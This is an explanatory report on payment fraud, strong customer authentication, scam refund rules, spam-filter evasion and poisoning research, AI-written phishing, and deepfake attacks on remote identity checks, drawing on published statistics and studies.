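These checks protect customers against people impersonating them. But according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls* (2025), authentication can confirm who is making a payment but not whether someone is deceiving them. For example, a caller posing as a police officer might persuade a woman to move €5,000 to a "safe account". She unlocks her phone with her fingerprint, and the code matches the amount and account number she typed in, so every check works as intended and the payment goes through.

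Asking for two proofs every time would slow down small purchases such as bus tickets, so there are exemptions. Banks may skip the proofs for contactless and other small payments, payments at toll gates, recurring payments, payments to recipients the customer has marked as trusted, and transfers between a customer's own accounts. Companies with their own secure payment systems are also exempt. A bank with a low fraud rate may skip the proofs for an online payment of up to €500 if it scores the payment as low-risk. A bank that uses an exemption must bear the loss if the payment turns out to be unauthorised.

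The requirement may also not apply when the merchant's bank is outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

### Fraud rates with and without authentication

The value of fraudulent payments across the EEA rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025). The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the EBA and the European Central Bank (2025) puts the increase at €602 million, or 17%, although the rounded totals suggest 20%.

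Fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments from 2022 to 2024, or €20 in every million. This rounded figure can hide changes, since 0.0017% and 0.0020% would both round to 0.002%. Between 2023 and 2024, the rate rose for credit transfers (payments sent from one bank account to another) and fell for cards.

| 2024 | Credit transfers | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €2.5 billion | €1.3 billion |
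| Change from 2023 | up 24% | up 4% |
| Share of all payments by value | 0.001% | 0.033% |
| Average fraudulent payment | €2,155 | €76 |
| Share of losses that customers bore | about 85% | 38% |

Card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it within the EEA, and three times the rate when the merchant's bank was outside the EEA. The gap was similar in Cyprus in the first half of 2025, when fraud took 0.011% of the value of authenticated card payments and 0.037% of the rest (Cyprus Mail, *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams*, 2026).

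Cross-border payments made up around 70% of European card fraud. The fraud rate for card payments to recipients outside the EEA was 17 times the rate for domestic ones. The lack of an authentication requirement probably explains part of this, and the EBA and ECB also blame poor cooperation between payment firms in different countries.

None of these comparisons measures the effect of authentication exactly, because banks don't choose at random which payments to authenticate. Authenticated credit transfers, by contrast, have a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the exemptions from authentication, which mostly cover transfers that few fraudsters would target, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

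Fraudsters may also be targeting payments that banks exempt from stronger authentication. In the second half of 2024, fraud made up 0.08% of the value of online and other remote card payments exempted as low-risk, and 0.11% of the value of those exempted as small. The average for all remote card payments that year was 0.091%, so the payments banks had judged low-risk were hardly safer than the rest.

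Most of the growth in European payment fraud between 2023 and 2024 came from deceiving the payer. Fraudulent credit transfers that involved manipulating the payer rose from about €1.3 billion to nearly €1.9 billion, or from 65% to 74% of all fraudulent credit transfers by value. In Ireland, payment fraud in general rose by more than a quarter in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

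### Scams and stolen passcodes in Britain

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, distinguishes unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. According to its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, unauthorised losses fell by 5% in 2025 to £703.4 million, while authorised losses rose by 19% to £576.4 million. Comparable figures for authorised fraud go back to 2020.

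| Year | Unauthorised losses | Authorised losses | Authorised cases | Card fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £783.8m | £420.7m | 154,614 | 7.6p |
| 2021 | £730.4m | £583.2m | 195,996 | 6.3p |
| 2022 | £726.9m | £485.2m | 207,372 | 6.0p |
| 2023 | £708.7m | £459.7m | 232,427 | 5.8p |
| 2024 | £744.2m | £484.0m | 231,474 | 6.0p |
| 2025 | £703.4m | £576.4m | 248,070 | 5.7p |

The trend before the 2025 jump was uneven. The number of scam cases fell by 0.4% in 2024 while losses rose by 5%, and even the losses of 2025 were below those of 2021. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports figures from the British payments regulator, which cover fewer kinds of payment. They show losses of £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18% less than a year earlier, and 13% fewer cases. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026)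 reports that authorised losses kept rising in the first half of 2026, by 22% to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million.

Card thieves have turned to deception too. Thieves who have stolen card details may still need a one-time passcode, so they trick the cardholder into revealing it. They use it to make a single purchase or to register the card in a digital wallet on their own phone. UK Finance counts this as unauthorised fraud, because the thief makes the payment.

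In another scheme, the criminal advertises cheap goods on a fake social media profile. When a shopper orders something, the criminal buys it from a real retailer with a stolen card and keeps the shopper's money. The shopper may receive what they ordered and so have no reason to complain.

UK Finance credits authentication with reducing the amount stolen per case of card fraud. In remote purchase fraud, where a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post, the average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But it had already fallen to about £218 by 2019, before the European requirement took effect, so authentication can explain only part of the drop. The number of cases more than doubled over the same period, to 3.2 million, and the total loss hardly changed.

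### Whether the same offenders moved

Stronger authentication almost certainly pushed criminals from stealing card details to deceiving customers into revealing passcodes, since nobody would steal passcodes if banks did not ask for them. It is much less clear whether it also pushed criminals towards investment, romance and purchase scams, which account for most of the growth in authorised losses.

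Attempted unauthorised fraud rose by roughly 6% in 2025, to about £2.4 billion, which suggests that card thieves did not simply switch to scams. This total combines what criminals stole with the £1.68 billion that UK Finance estimates banks prevented, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal.

Remote banking fraud, in which criminals get into accounts online, by phone or through an app, is an exception. Attempts fell by about 16%, or £64 million, and some of the offenders may have turned to scams. But the scams most similar to remote banking fraud, in which a caller poses as the victim's bank or the police, caused smaller losses in 2025 than in any year since 2020.

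The longer record is also mixed. Unauthorised and authorised losses moved in opposite directions in 2021 and 2025, as would be expected if fraud were shifting from one type to the other, but both fell in 2022 and 2023 and both rose in 2024. In Europe, the value of fraudulent transfers that involved manipulating the payer rose by more than €0.5 billion in 2024, while the value of other fraudulent transfers fell by only about €0.06 billion.

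BioCatch, which sells fraud detection and helped produce UK Finance's report, believes that criminals have shifted "from hacking systems to manipulating people". Its data from nine British financial institutions show 62% more attempted scams in 2025 and less use of malware. This is evidence of a change in methods, but not of who is using them. Criminals also still impersonate customers. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports that members of the fraud prevention body Cifas filed over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of a year, and that account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase.

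Scams may have grown for reasons unrelated to authentication. UK Finance attributes the rise in investment scams to fraudulent adverts and social media posts that promise high returns. It also records a loss only once the fraud is confirmed, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, so some losses recorded in 2025 come from scams that began much earlier.

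Criminologists who review crime prevention projects often find only partial displacement, with some offenders moving to another target or method and others committing fewer crimes. Much of that research concerns offences such as burglary, where moving may mean trying another street, so it is an imperfect guide to online fraud. A fraudster can reach victims anywhere, but someone skilled at buying and using stolen card numbers may not be good at spending weeks winning a stranger's trust.

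### What losses would have been

Showing that a defence reduced losses despite displacement would require comparing what criminals took with what they would have taken without it, which nobody can observe. The £1.68 billion in fraud that banks prevented is a poor estimate of the difference, because a thief who tries five cards before one works may add four prevented frauds to the total.

Card spending gives another rough estimate. In 2020, fraud took 7.6p of every £100 that people spent on British cards, and in 2025 it took 5.7p. If the rate had stayed at its 2020 level, card fraud in 2025 would have cost

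£594.9 million × 7.6 / 5.7 = £793 million,

which is about £198 million more than it did. Authorised losses grew by £156 million between the same two years. So even if displacement from cards caused all of that growth, which is unlikely, total losses would still have been lower than without the improvement.

This result depends heavily on the starting year. Measured from 2021, the saving on cards is only about £63 million, and authorised losses fell by £7 million, so there was no increase that displacement could explain. The pandemic also makes 2020 an unusual baseline. Authentication was only one of several defences, so the whole saving cannot be attributed to it.

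Fraud can also fall as a share of the value of payments while rising as a share of their number. Between 2022 and 2024, the value of fraud on instant transfers in the euro area grew by 59%, while the value of all instant transfers grew by 74%, so fraudsters took a smaller share of the money. But the number of frauds grew by 175%, compared with 98% for all instant transfers. An instant transfer was therefore more likely to be fraudulent in 2024 than in 2022, although the average fraud was smaller.

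### Making banks refund victims

European banks have had less reason to stop scams than theft, since customers bear most of the losses on credit transfers. The EBA and ECB suggest that some banks may treat every authenticated payment as authorised by the customer, which would leave deceived customers with the loss.

Britain made refunds for deceived payers mandatory in October 2024, replacing a voluntary code. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains that the sending and receiving firms share the cost. The requirement covers domestic transfers of up to £85,000 by individuals, charities and very small businesses, who have 13 months to claim. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that in the first 18 months victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases the requirement covered. Firms rejected 3% of claims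 because the customer had not taken enough care.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that payment firms had strengthened their controls since 2023 and that the refund requirement was a significant reason, though not the only one. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), the evaluation found that losses fell by £73 million a year and that there were about 35,000 fewer scams. The regulator saw no evidence that the promise of a refund had made customers significantly more careless.

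Differences in counting help explain the contrast between the £73 million fall and UK Finance's 19% rise. According to the PSR, Frontier Economics dates a scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the firm closed the claim. A payment into a fake investment in 2023 therefore counts towards UK Finance's 2025 total if the firm closed the claim in 2025. UK Finance also includes international transfers and payments by larger businesses. Dating scams by payment misses recent ones that victims have not yet noticed.

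Some scammers may have moved to payments the requirement does not cover. In *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, Frontier Economics judges that the fall in scams probably outweighed both this shift and the costs to payment firms.

Scammers also appear to choose where to receive the money. According to Plenitude Consulting, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received fraud at 41 times the rate of those groups. Firms that hosted scammers' accounts used to have little to lose from them, which may explain the difference. They now have to help refund the victims, and the firms with the most fraud have since improved the most, which fits this explanation.

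### Checking payees and adverts

Before a transfer goes through, the payer's bank can also ask the recipient's bank whether the name the payer typed matches the account, and warn the payer if it does not. Britain has such a system. Most payment firms in the euro area have had to run these checks since 9 October 2025, according to Huertas and Schmidt in *Reviewing EU Payments, Crypto-Assets and AI-linked fraud trends*.

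A name check helps most when the victim means to pay someone genuine. A house buyer, for example, may get an email, seemingly from their solicitor, with new account details. Such scams, including calls from fraudsters posing as a bank, made up over half of Britain's losses to authorised payment fraud in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. UK Finance believes name checks and warnings help catch them, but nobody has isolated their effect.

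A name check does not protect a victim who intends to pay the scammer, for instance because they believe the investment on offer is real. Losses from such scams rose by about £113 million (35%) in 2025, to £437 million. Losses from misdirected payments fell by about £21 million, so scammers switching directly from one kind to the other would explain less than a fifth of the rise.

Investment scams are also hard for fraud-scoring software to detect because they often start with small payments that look normal. Later payments give the bank more chances to notice the scam. The average romance scam involves 9.7 payments, so a bank that recognises the scam at the fourth or fifth could still prevent much of the loss.

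Bank staff can ask questions that software usually does not. In April 2025, two customers who had paid roofers £16,000 returned to a British bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van and arrested them. According to UK Finance, calls like this prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025, but they depend on the victim coming to a branch.

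Most scams start somewhere the bank cannot see. According to UK Finance, 66% of British cases in 2025 began online and 17% by phone or text message. The online cases were usually smaller and made up 32% of losses. Banks want the law to make online marketplaces verify their sellers, and to make technology and phone companies help pay for fraud prevention. Banks have an interest in these changes because they alone must currently refund victims.

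Little evidence exists so far on how well such duties would work. In one trial, UK Finance shared information with a major online platform, which then detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. UK Finance did not report how many scams this prevented or whether the advertisers came back with new adverts. The regulator plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use, and PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation in December on the refund requirement.

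## Email spam filters

Many scams begin with an email, which gives the recipient's email provider a chance to block them before anyone reads it. Providers learn about their mistakes much sooner than banks do, because users report spam within hours. Researchers have studied the contest between spammers and filters unusually closely, helped by open-source filters and large public archives of spam.

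### How a word-based filter adds up a score

A naive Bayes filter, the standard type in the early 2000s, learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. It weights each word by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. Words more common in spam therefore get positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail get negative ones. The filter is called "naive" because it treats words as unrelated, even though words like "credit" and "card" often appear together. The figures in this table are invented.

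| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 10% | 0.2% | +3.9 |
| cheap | 12% | 2% | +1.8 |
| order | 15% | 10% | +0.4 |
| meeting | 2% | 12% | −1.8 |
| thanks | 10% | 40% | −1.4 |
| attached | 5% | 15% | −1.1 |

If half of all mail is spam, a message containing "cheap", "pills" and "order" scores 6.1, or odds of about 450 to 1 that it is spam. A filter that blocks anything scoring above 3.0, or odds of 20 to 1, would block this message. If the spammer adds "meeting", "thanks" and "attached", the score falls by 4.3 to 1.8, and the message gets through with its advert unchanged.

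### Misspellings and added words

Spammers also tried to disguise words that filters associate with spam, for example by writing "vi@gra". A filter that has never seen this spelling has no weight for it. But once users report a few such messages, the misspelling becomes a better sign of spam than the correct word, because hardly any legitimate mail contains it. Filter makers also wrote rules by hand. SpamAssassin, a free filter, adds up points for each rule that a message matches and usually treats a total of 5 or more as spam. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) quotes one of its rules, which looks for four misspellings of "Viagra".

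Added words are harder to deal with, because honest people use them too. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. The table shows the results.

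| How the spammer chose the words | Test messages sent | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in public texts but rare in spam | 0 | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing the filter | 3,000–4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Best good words found by testing the filter | 62,000–69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because spammers had already used so many of them that the words made an email look more like spam. Testing words against the filter worked much better. The spammer starts with a message that the filter only just blocks, adds one word at a time, and keeps the words that get it through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many accounts the filter covers. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that covers 1,000 accounts.

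The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when not under attack. But it relied more on words with very large weights, so an attacker who found those words needed to add fewer words to beat it. Training the filter to use smaller weights forced the attacker to add 60–100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

Retraining the filters helped most. When a spammer could add up to 100 words to a message, the original filters blocked between 63% and 99.9% less spam than before. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on mail that included the disguised spam, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. However, the final test used the same word lists as the retraining data, so it shows only that a filter can recover from an attack it has been retrained on. A spammer with a new list would have an advantage until the next retraining.

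Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes another proposal, in which a filter would treat common words as neutral and rely on words peculiar to one person's mail, such as the jargon of their job, because a stranger could not guess them. A bank has a similar advantage when it knows its customer's purchases, but this approach requires a separate filter for each user.

### Pictures and hijacked accounts

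Spammers could avoid word weights by putting the advert in a picture. The security company Kaspersky singled out graphical methods as the distinguishing feature of spam in 2006. Filter makers responded with software that read the text in pictures or recognised pictures it had seen before. Spammers then distorted the letters and altered each copy slightly. But filters could still check where the email came from.

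Spammers had been sending much of their mail directly from hijacked computers, but email providers could block those computers' network addresses. Spammers then had the hijacked computers log in to free webmail services and send spam from accounts there (CircleID, 2011). Other providers could not block a webmail service without also blocking its honest customers, so the webmail company had to stop the abuse itself. It can limit how much each account sends, or make a suspicious sender solve a puzzle. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on his work at Google, Bursztein (2018) notes that such limits also give criminals a reason to create fake accounts and hijack more computers, and that black markets now sell both accounts and network addresses.

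### A game between the filter and the spammer

Filter makers generally waited for a new trick and then responded to it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tried to calculate the response in advance by treating spam filtering as a game. In their experiments the two sides had these payoffs:

| Outcome | Spammer | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spam gets through | +20 | −1 |
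| Filter blocks spam | 0 | +1 |
| Legitimate mail gets through | 0 | +1 |
| Filter blocks legitimate mail | 0 | −10, −100 or −1,000 |

These payoffs determine the filter's threshold. If blocking a legitimate email carries a penalty of L, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + L)/2. This threshold is 5.5 to 1 when L is 10 and about 500 to 1 when L is 1,000.

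Changing a message also takes effort and can spoil the advert. In the simplest version, each added word reduces the spammer's gain by 1, so it is worth adding up to 20. The spammer's best reply to a fixed filter is the set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold with the smallest loss, or no changes if even that loss is more than 20. When every added word causes the same loss, the spammer adds the most innocent words first and stops as soon as the message passes. In the invented example above, the score has to fall by 3.1. "Meeting" and "thanks" together lower it by 3.2, so "attached" is unnecessary.

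The filter can use the same reasoning in reverse. When a message x′ arrives, it considers every spam message x that the spammer would have turned into x′. If A(x) is the spammer's best disguise for x, the chance that a spam email arrives looking like x′ is

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x with A(x) = x′.

The filter then compares this with the chance of seeing x′ in legitimate mail. A message now looks suspicious if it only just passes and would fail if either "meeting" or "thanks" were removed.

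Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics discussion list, which included 481 spam messages. With L at 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 of them before the spammer disguised any. When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the filter that anticipated the disguise missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the one that anticipated the disguise missed 164.

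These results depend on strong assumptions. The spammer and the filter's designer must both know all the costs and payoffs, and the spammer must also know every weight in the filter. Yet the spammer must believe that the filter isn't designed to catch disguised spam, while the designer assumes that the spammer always finds the lowest-cost disguise. The results also require that no one has tampered with the filter's training data. Lowd and Meek called the assumptions about the spammer unrealistic.

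This filter could miss spam from careless spammers. It checks only for the smallest disguise that would work, so a spammer who adds a few more innocent words than necessary might get through. A spammer who disguises nothing might also get through, because the filter is designed on the assumption that spammers will alter any message it would have caught, and it therefore rates obvious spam as more likely to be genuine. Dalvi and colleagues present this as a benefit because it reduced the number of legitimate emails blocked.

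When the two sides kept playing, the game never reached a stable outcome. After the spammer overused a set of innocent words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once the words became innocent again, the spammer went back to them. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

### Which tricks died out

Real spam comes from many people with different skills and software. In 2006 Calton Pu and Steve Webb used SpamAssassin's tests to track spamming techniques through several years of archived spam. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, report that Pu and Webb classified 48% of 495 techniques as extinct because their use had fallen to nearly zero. Another 13% persisted, and use of the remaining 39% rose and fell without a clear pattern.

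Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study with 169,274 spam emails, mostly from South African mail servers, and found that about half the techniques had died out and 31% persisted. These percentages are only roughly comparable with Pu and Webb's. Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own definitions because the originals were not published, and their "extinct" group could include techniques that had never appeared in their sample.

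A technique can also die out for reasons unrelated to filters. Guerra and colleagues looked for an effect of filtering by running six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam emails from 1998 to 2010. New rules generally matched less spam after their release than before, which suggests that spammers reacted to them. This table shows how common some techniques were before and after SpamAssassin had a rule against them.

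| Technique | Share of spam before the rule | Share of spam after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message identifier | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a string of numbers as its name | 2% | 9% |

Guerra and colleagues list ten techniques as the most persistent, and five of them concern the name that the sending computer gives when it contacts the receiving server. Spammers can correct an invalid date at once by updating their mailing program, but it is harder to make thousands of hijacked home computers look like a company's mail server.

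*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005), by one of the filter's developers, uses one rule's history to argue that some rules stay effective for a long time even though spammers can read them. The rule recognised a particular format for the line separating the parts of an email. It matched 17% of the developers' spam collection and no legitimate mail.

Spammers also kept using old techniques long after better ones appeared. In 2010 the newest version of SpamAssassin matched the most rules on about 60% of the spam, but the 2007 version matched more on over 15%. Some spammers may not have updated their software. Guerra and colleagues warn that a filter designed to anticipate one constantly improving opponent may let old spam back in, and suggest running old and new filters together.

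### Poisoning the training mail

Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. Their attacker sends spam filled with ordinary words. When the filter is trained on these emails, correctly labeled as spam, it learns to associate ordinary words with spam. It then blocks legitimate mail, and the user may turn it off.

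SpamBayes first gives each word a raw score:

share of spam containing it / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

Suppose the training data consists of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a client's surname appears in 2 of the spam emails and 20 of the legitimate ones. The surname's spam score is 9%. If the attacker sends 101 emails containing the name, its score rises to 83%. A common word that appears in 200 spam and 2,000 legitimate emails also starts at 9% but rises only to 13%. The attack therefore raises the scores of rarer words the most, including the personal ones that are hardest for a spammer to imitate.

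Nelson and colleagues built attack emails from 90,000 words used in online discussion groups. With 101 of these emails in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so a limit on length would have exposed this version of the attack.

A smaller attack can hide one particular email. A contractor might send spam containing a rival's name and products, so that the customer's filter blocks the rival's bid. In a test with 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email got the filter to misclassify it 60% of the time.

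One defence trains a small filter with and without each new email, and rejects the email if including it makes the filter noticeably worse. This caught every dictionary-style attack email without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against attacks that target a single email, because training on the attack messages had little effect on how the filter classified other mail. Another defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to account for the way the attack shifted its scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter marked nearly all spam as unsure.

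### False votes at Gmail

Large providers train their spam filters mainly on reports from users, who click a button to mark an email as spam or legitimate. These reports are not always correct. When Lowd and Meek tested their filters on messages labelled by Hotmail users, they allowed a false positive rate of 10%, partly because users had mislabelled some messages or disagreed about what counts as spam.

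Spammers can exploit the "not spam" button by sending spam to many accounts they control and marking it as legitimate. Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced groups regularly did this to Gmail, with at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say whether any of them changed how the filter classified mail. Someone can also falsely report a competitor's legitimate messages as abuse to get them blocked.

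Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or network addresses can supply. Engineers can also test a new filter alongside the old one, as payment processors do, and investigate if the two disagree more than expected. They can also keep a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify correctly before deployment. An attacker who cannot alter this collection will find it harder to damage the filter unnoticed, though the collection only covers the kinds of message that somebody thought to include.

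### Why most spam still fails

In 2023 Google said Gmail blocked over 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. At that rate, up to about 15 million a day would still get through. Google calculated the figure itself and can count only the missed messages it knows about.

Large providers have an advantage because spam usually arrives in bulk. If a million Gmail users are about to receive the same advert, reports from the first few hundred can protect the rest. To prevent this, spammers have to vary their messages enough while still getting them past several kinds of check. According to Bursztein, Gmail combines a system that tracks senders' reputations with at least two different machine-learning models. One spammer found that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments, and used a hidden one to mention many respectable websites. That might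 improve the message's content score, but it would not improve the sender's reputation.

Reputation is only useful if spammers cannot borrow someone else's, and the basic email system lets anyone type any address in the "From" field. Three standards now make this harder:

- With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
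- With DMARC, the receiver checks that the domain in the "From" field matches one that passed either of these tests. The owner can ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate them with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and to keep the share that users report as spam below 0.3%.

A spammer can register a new domain and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, since they verify which domain sent a message, not whether the message is honest. But the new domain has no established reputation to help its mail get through, and it soon gets a bad one. A hijacked account is more useful because its mail passes these checks and benefits from the owner's history, at least until the provider notices unusual behaviour.

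Filters can also succeed without being perfect, because most spam earns little per message. As an invented example, suppose a spammer sends 10 million emails for $100, and one in a million delivered emails leads to a $50 sale. With no filter, the campaign earns $500. If a filter blocks 99% of the emails, the campaign earns $5 on average and loses money. A trick that doubles the share getting through to 2% would raise earnings only to $10, so it may not be worth the trouble. A criminal who hopes to trick one company into a $50,000 payment has reason to put far more effort into each email.

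CircleID noted in 2011 that ordinary advertising spam had become less profitable and that spammers were changing tactics. Wang, Irani and Pu examined 15 years of archived spam in *Is Email Business Dying?* and concluded that the spam business had become more erratic but was not dying.

### Spam written by language models

A language model can produce many versions of a message, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise copies. It can also remove the spelling mistakes that might alert a reader. In a 2025 study described by Columbia Engineering, researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that language models had written at least 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025. The share was only about 14% for emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain money. The researchers set their detectors of AI-written text using emails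 from before ChatGPT's release, which were almost certainly written by people.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) claims more than its data support, because it studied malicious emails that Barracuda had already detected, not spam that reached inboxes. The data are good evidence that spammers use language models, but they cannot show whether this gets more spam past filters, because they exclude the emails that Barracuda missed. Barracuda also says that attackers appear to be testing different wordings to see which work best. The reworded copies it found are consistent with that, but a spammer who only wanted to avoid sending identical messages would produce them too.

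The study's lead author, Hao, said attackers were mainly using AI to improve their writing and had not changed their strategies. His colleague Cidon was more worried about cheap voice cloning, which he expected to make impersonation much more effective, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*.

Personal details seem to matter more than fluent writing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which software searched the web for information about 7,700 participants and wrote each of them a phishing email. People clicked on these emails almost three times as often as on generic phishing emails, and it made little difference whether a person or a language model had written the generic ones. The researchers judged the cost of personalising the emails to be minimal. It is minimal for phishing, where one success can be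 valuable, but even a fifth of a cent per email would add $20,000 to the hypothetical 10-million-message campaign's cost.

Criminals do not yet seem to personalise phishing emails much. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares real phishing emails from a widely used industry database with test emails that AI wrote using people's social media posts. The real emails scored 8.6% for personalisation and the test emails 75–92%. Language models did the scoring, and some of their labels look generous. They classified 66% of the 6,000 real emails as targeted and personalised attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.6% score. The database also consists of phishing that somebody noticed and reported, so it may under-represent the most convincing emails.

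Defenders use language models too. Cloudflare, which sells email security, says it uses them to search for types of phishing that its filters miss, instead of waiting for customers to report them. It says this led to much less "customer friction". Complaints may have fallen because the filters improved, or because users failed to spot better-written phishing.

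## Face checks when an account is opened remotely

Payment scammers need accounts to receive the money, and one way to get them is to open them in other people's names. Many banks let new customers open an account on a phone. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video. Software then examines the document, compares its photo with the selfie, and runs a liveness test, meant to show that a real person is in front of the camera.

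A Dutch man got past these checks at the bank ABN AMRO with altered images of his own face, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Some of the identity documents he used came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their ID. The bank discovered the fraud when one application combined a woman's document with a man's selfie. The man told the court he knew nothing about the deepfakes.

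In June 2026 the man who had opened ABN Amro accounts with deepfake photos of victims was sentenced to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended. The court also ordered him to pay the bank over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). By then the count of his accounts had risen to 47. Some had been used for scams in which a caller poses as the bank's helpdesk, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026).

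### Checking the document and matching the face

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products for each step in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes the test of seven document checkers, which used genuine documents from Maryland and California and fakes from a government laboratory. Only one product met the department's minimum standards for both accepting genuine documents and rejecting fakes. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. A third rejected over 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so a fake was more likely to pass than a genuine document.

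Products did better at matching the selfie to the document. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 met all the minimum standards. But the median product's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the document. A thief with many stolen documents can exploit this by choosing one that belongs to someone demographically similar.

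### Printed photographs and masks

A liveness test must detect presentation attacks, in which someone shows a fake to the camera. *Remote Identity Proofing* (2022), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists photographs, replayed videos, three-dimensional masks and deepfakes. The largest public test of defences against physical fakes is *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), from the US standards institute NIST. It tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users. The table shows the best result for each kind of impersonation when the algorithm wrongly rejected 1% of genuine images.

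| Attack | Share missed by the best algorithm |
|---|---|
| Printed photo or tablet screen, with its frame and the person's hands usually in view | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in so that neither is visible | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% |
| Undisclosed attack, type 7 | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed attack, type 1 | 7% |
| Undisclosed attack, type 4 | 13% |

Most algorithms did much worse than this. Zooming in raised every algorithm's error rate, sometimes by a lot, which suggests that they relied partly on seeing the edge of a tablet or somebody's fingers. An attacker can keep both out of the frame. NIST named only the attacks that several developers could already detect well, partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular fakes.

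The Department of Homeland Security's liveness results were also uneven. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive products, which ask nothing of the user, met the minimum standard for catching attacks. That product, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. One of the six active products, which require the user to do something, missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

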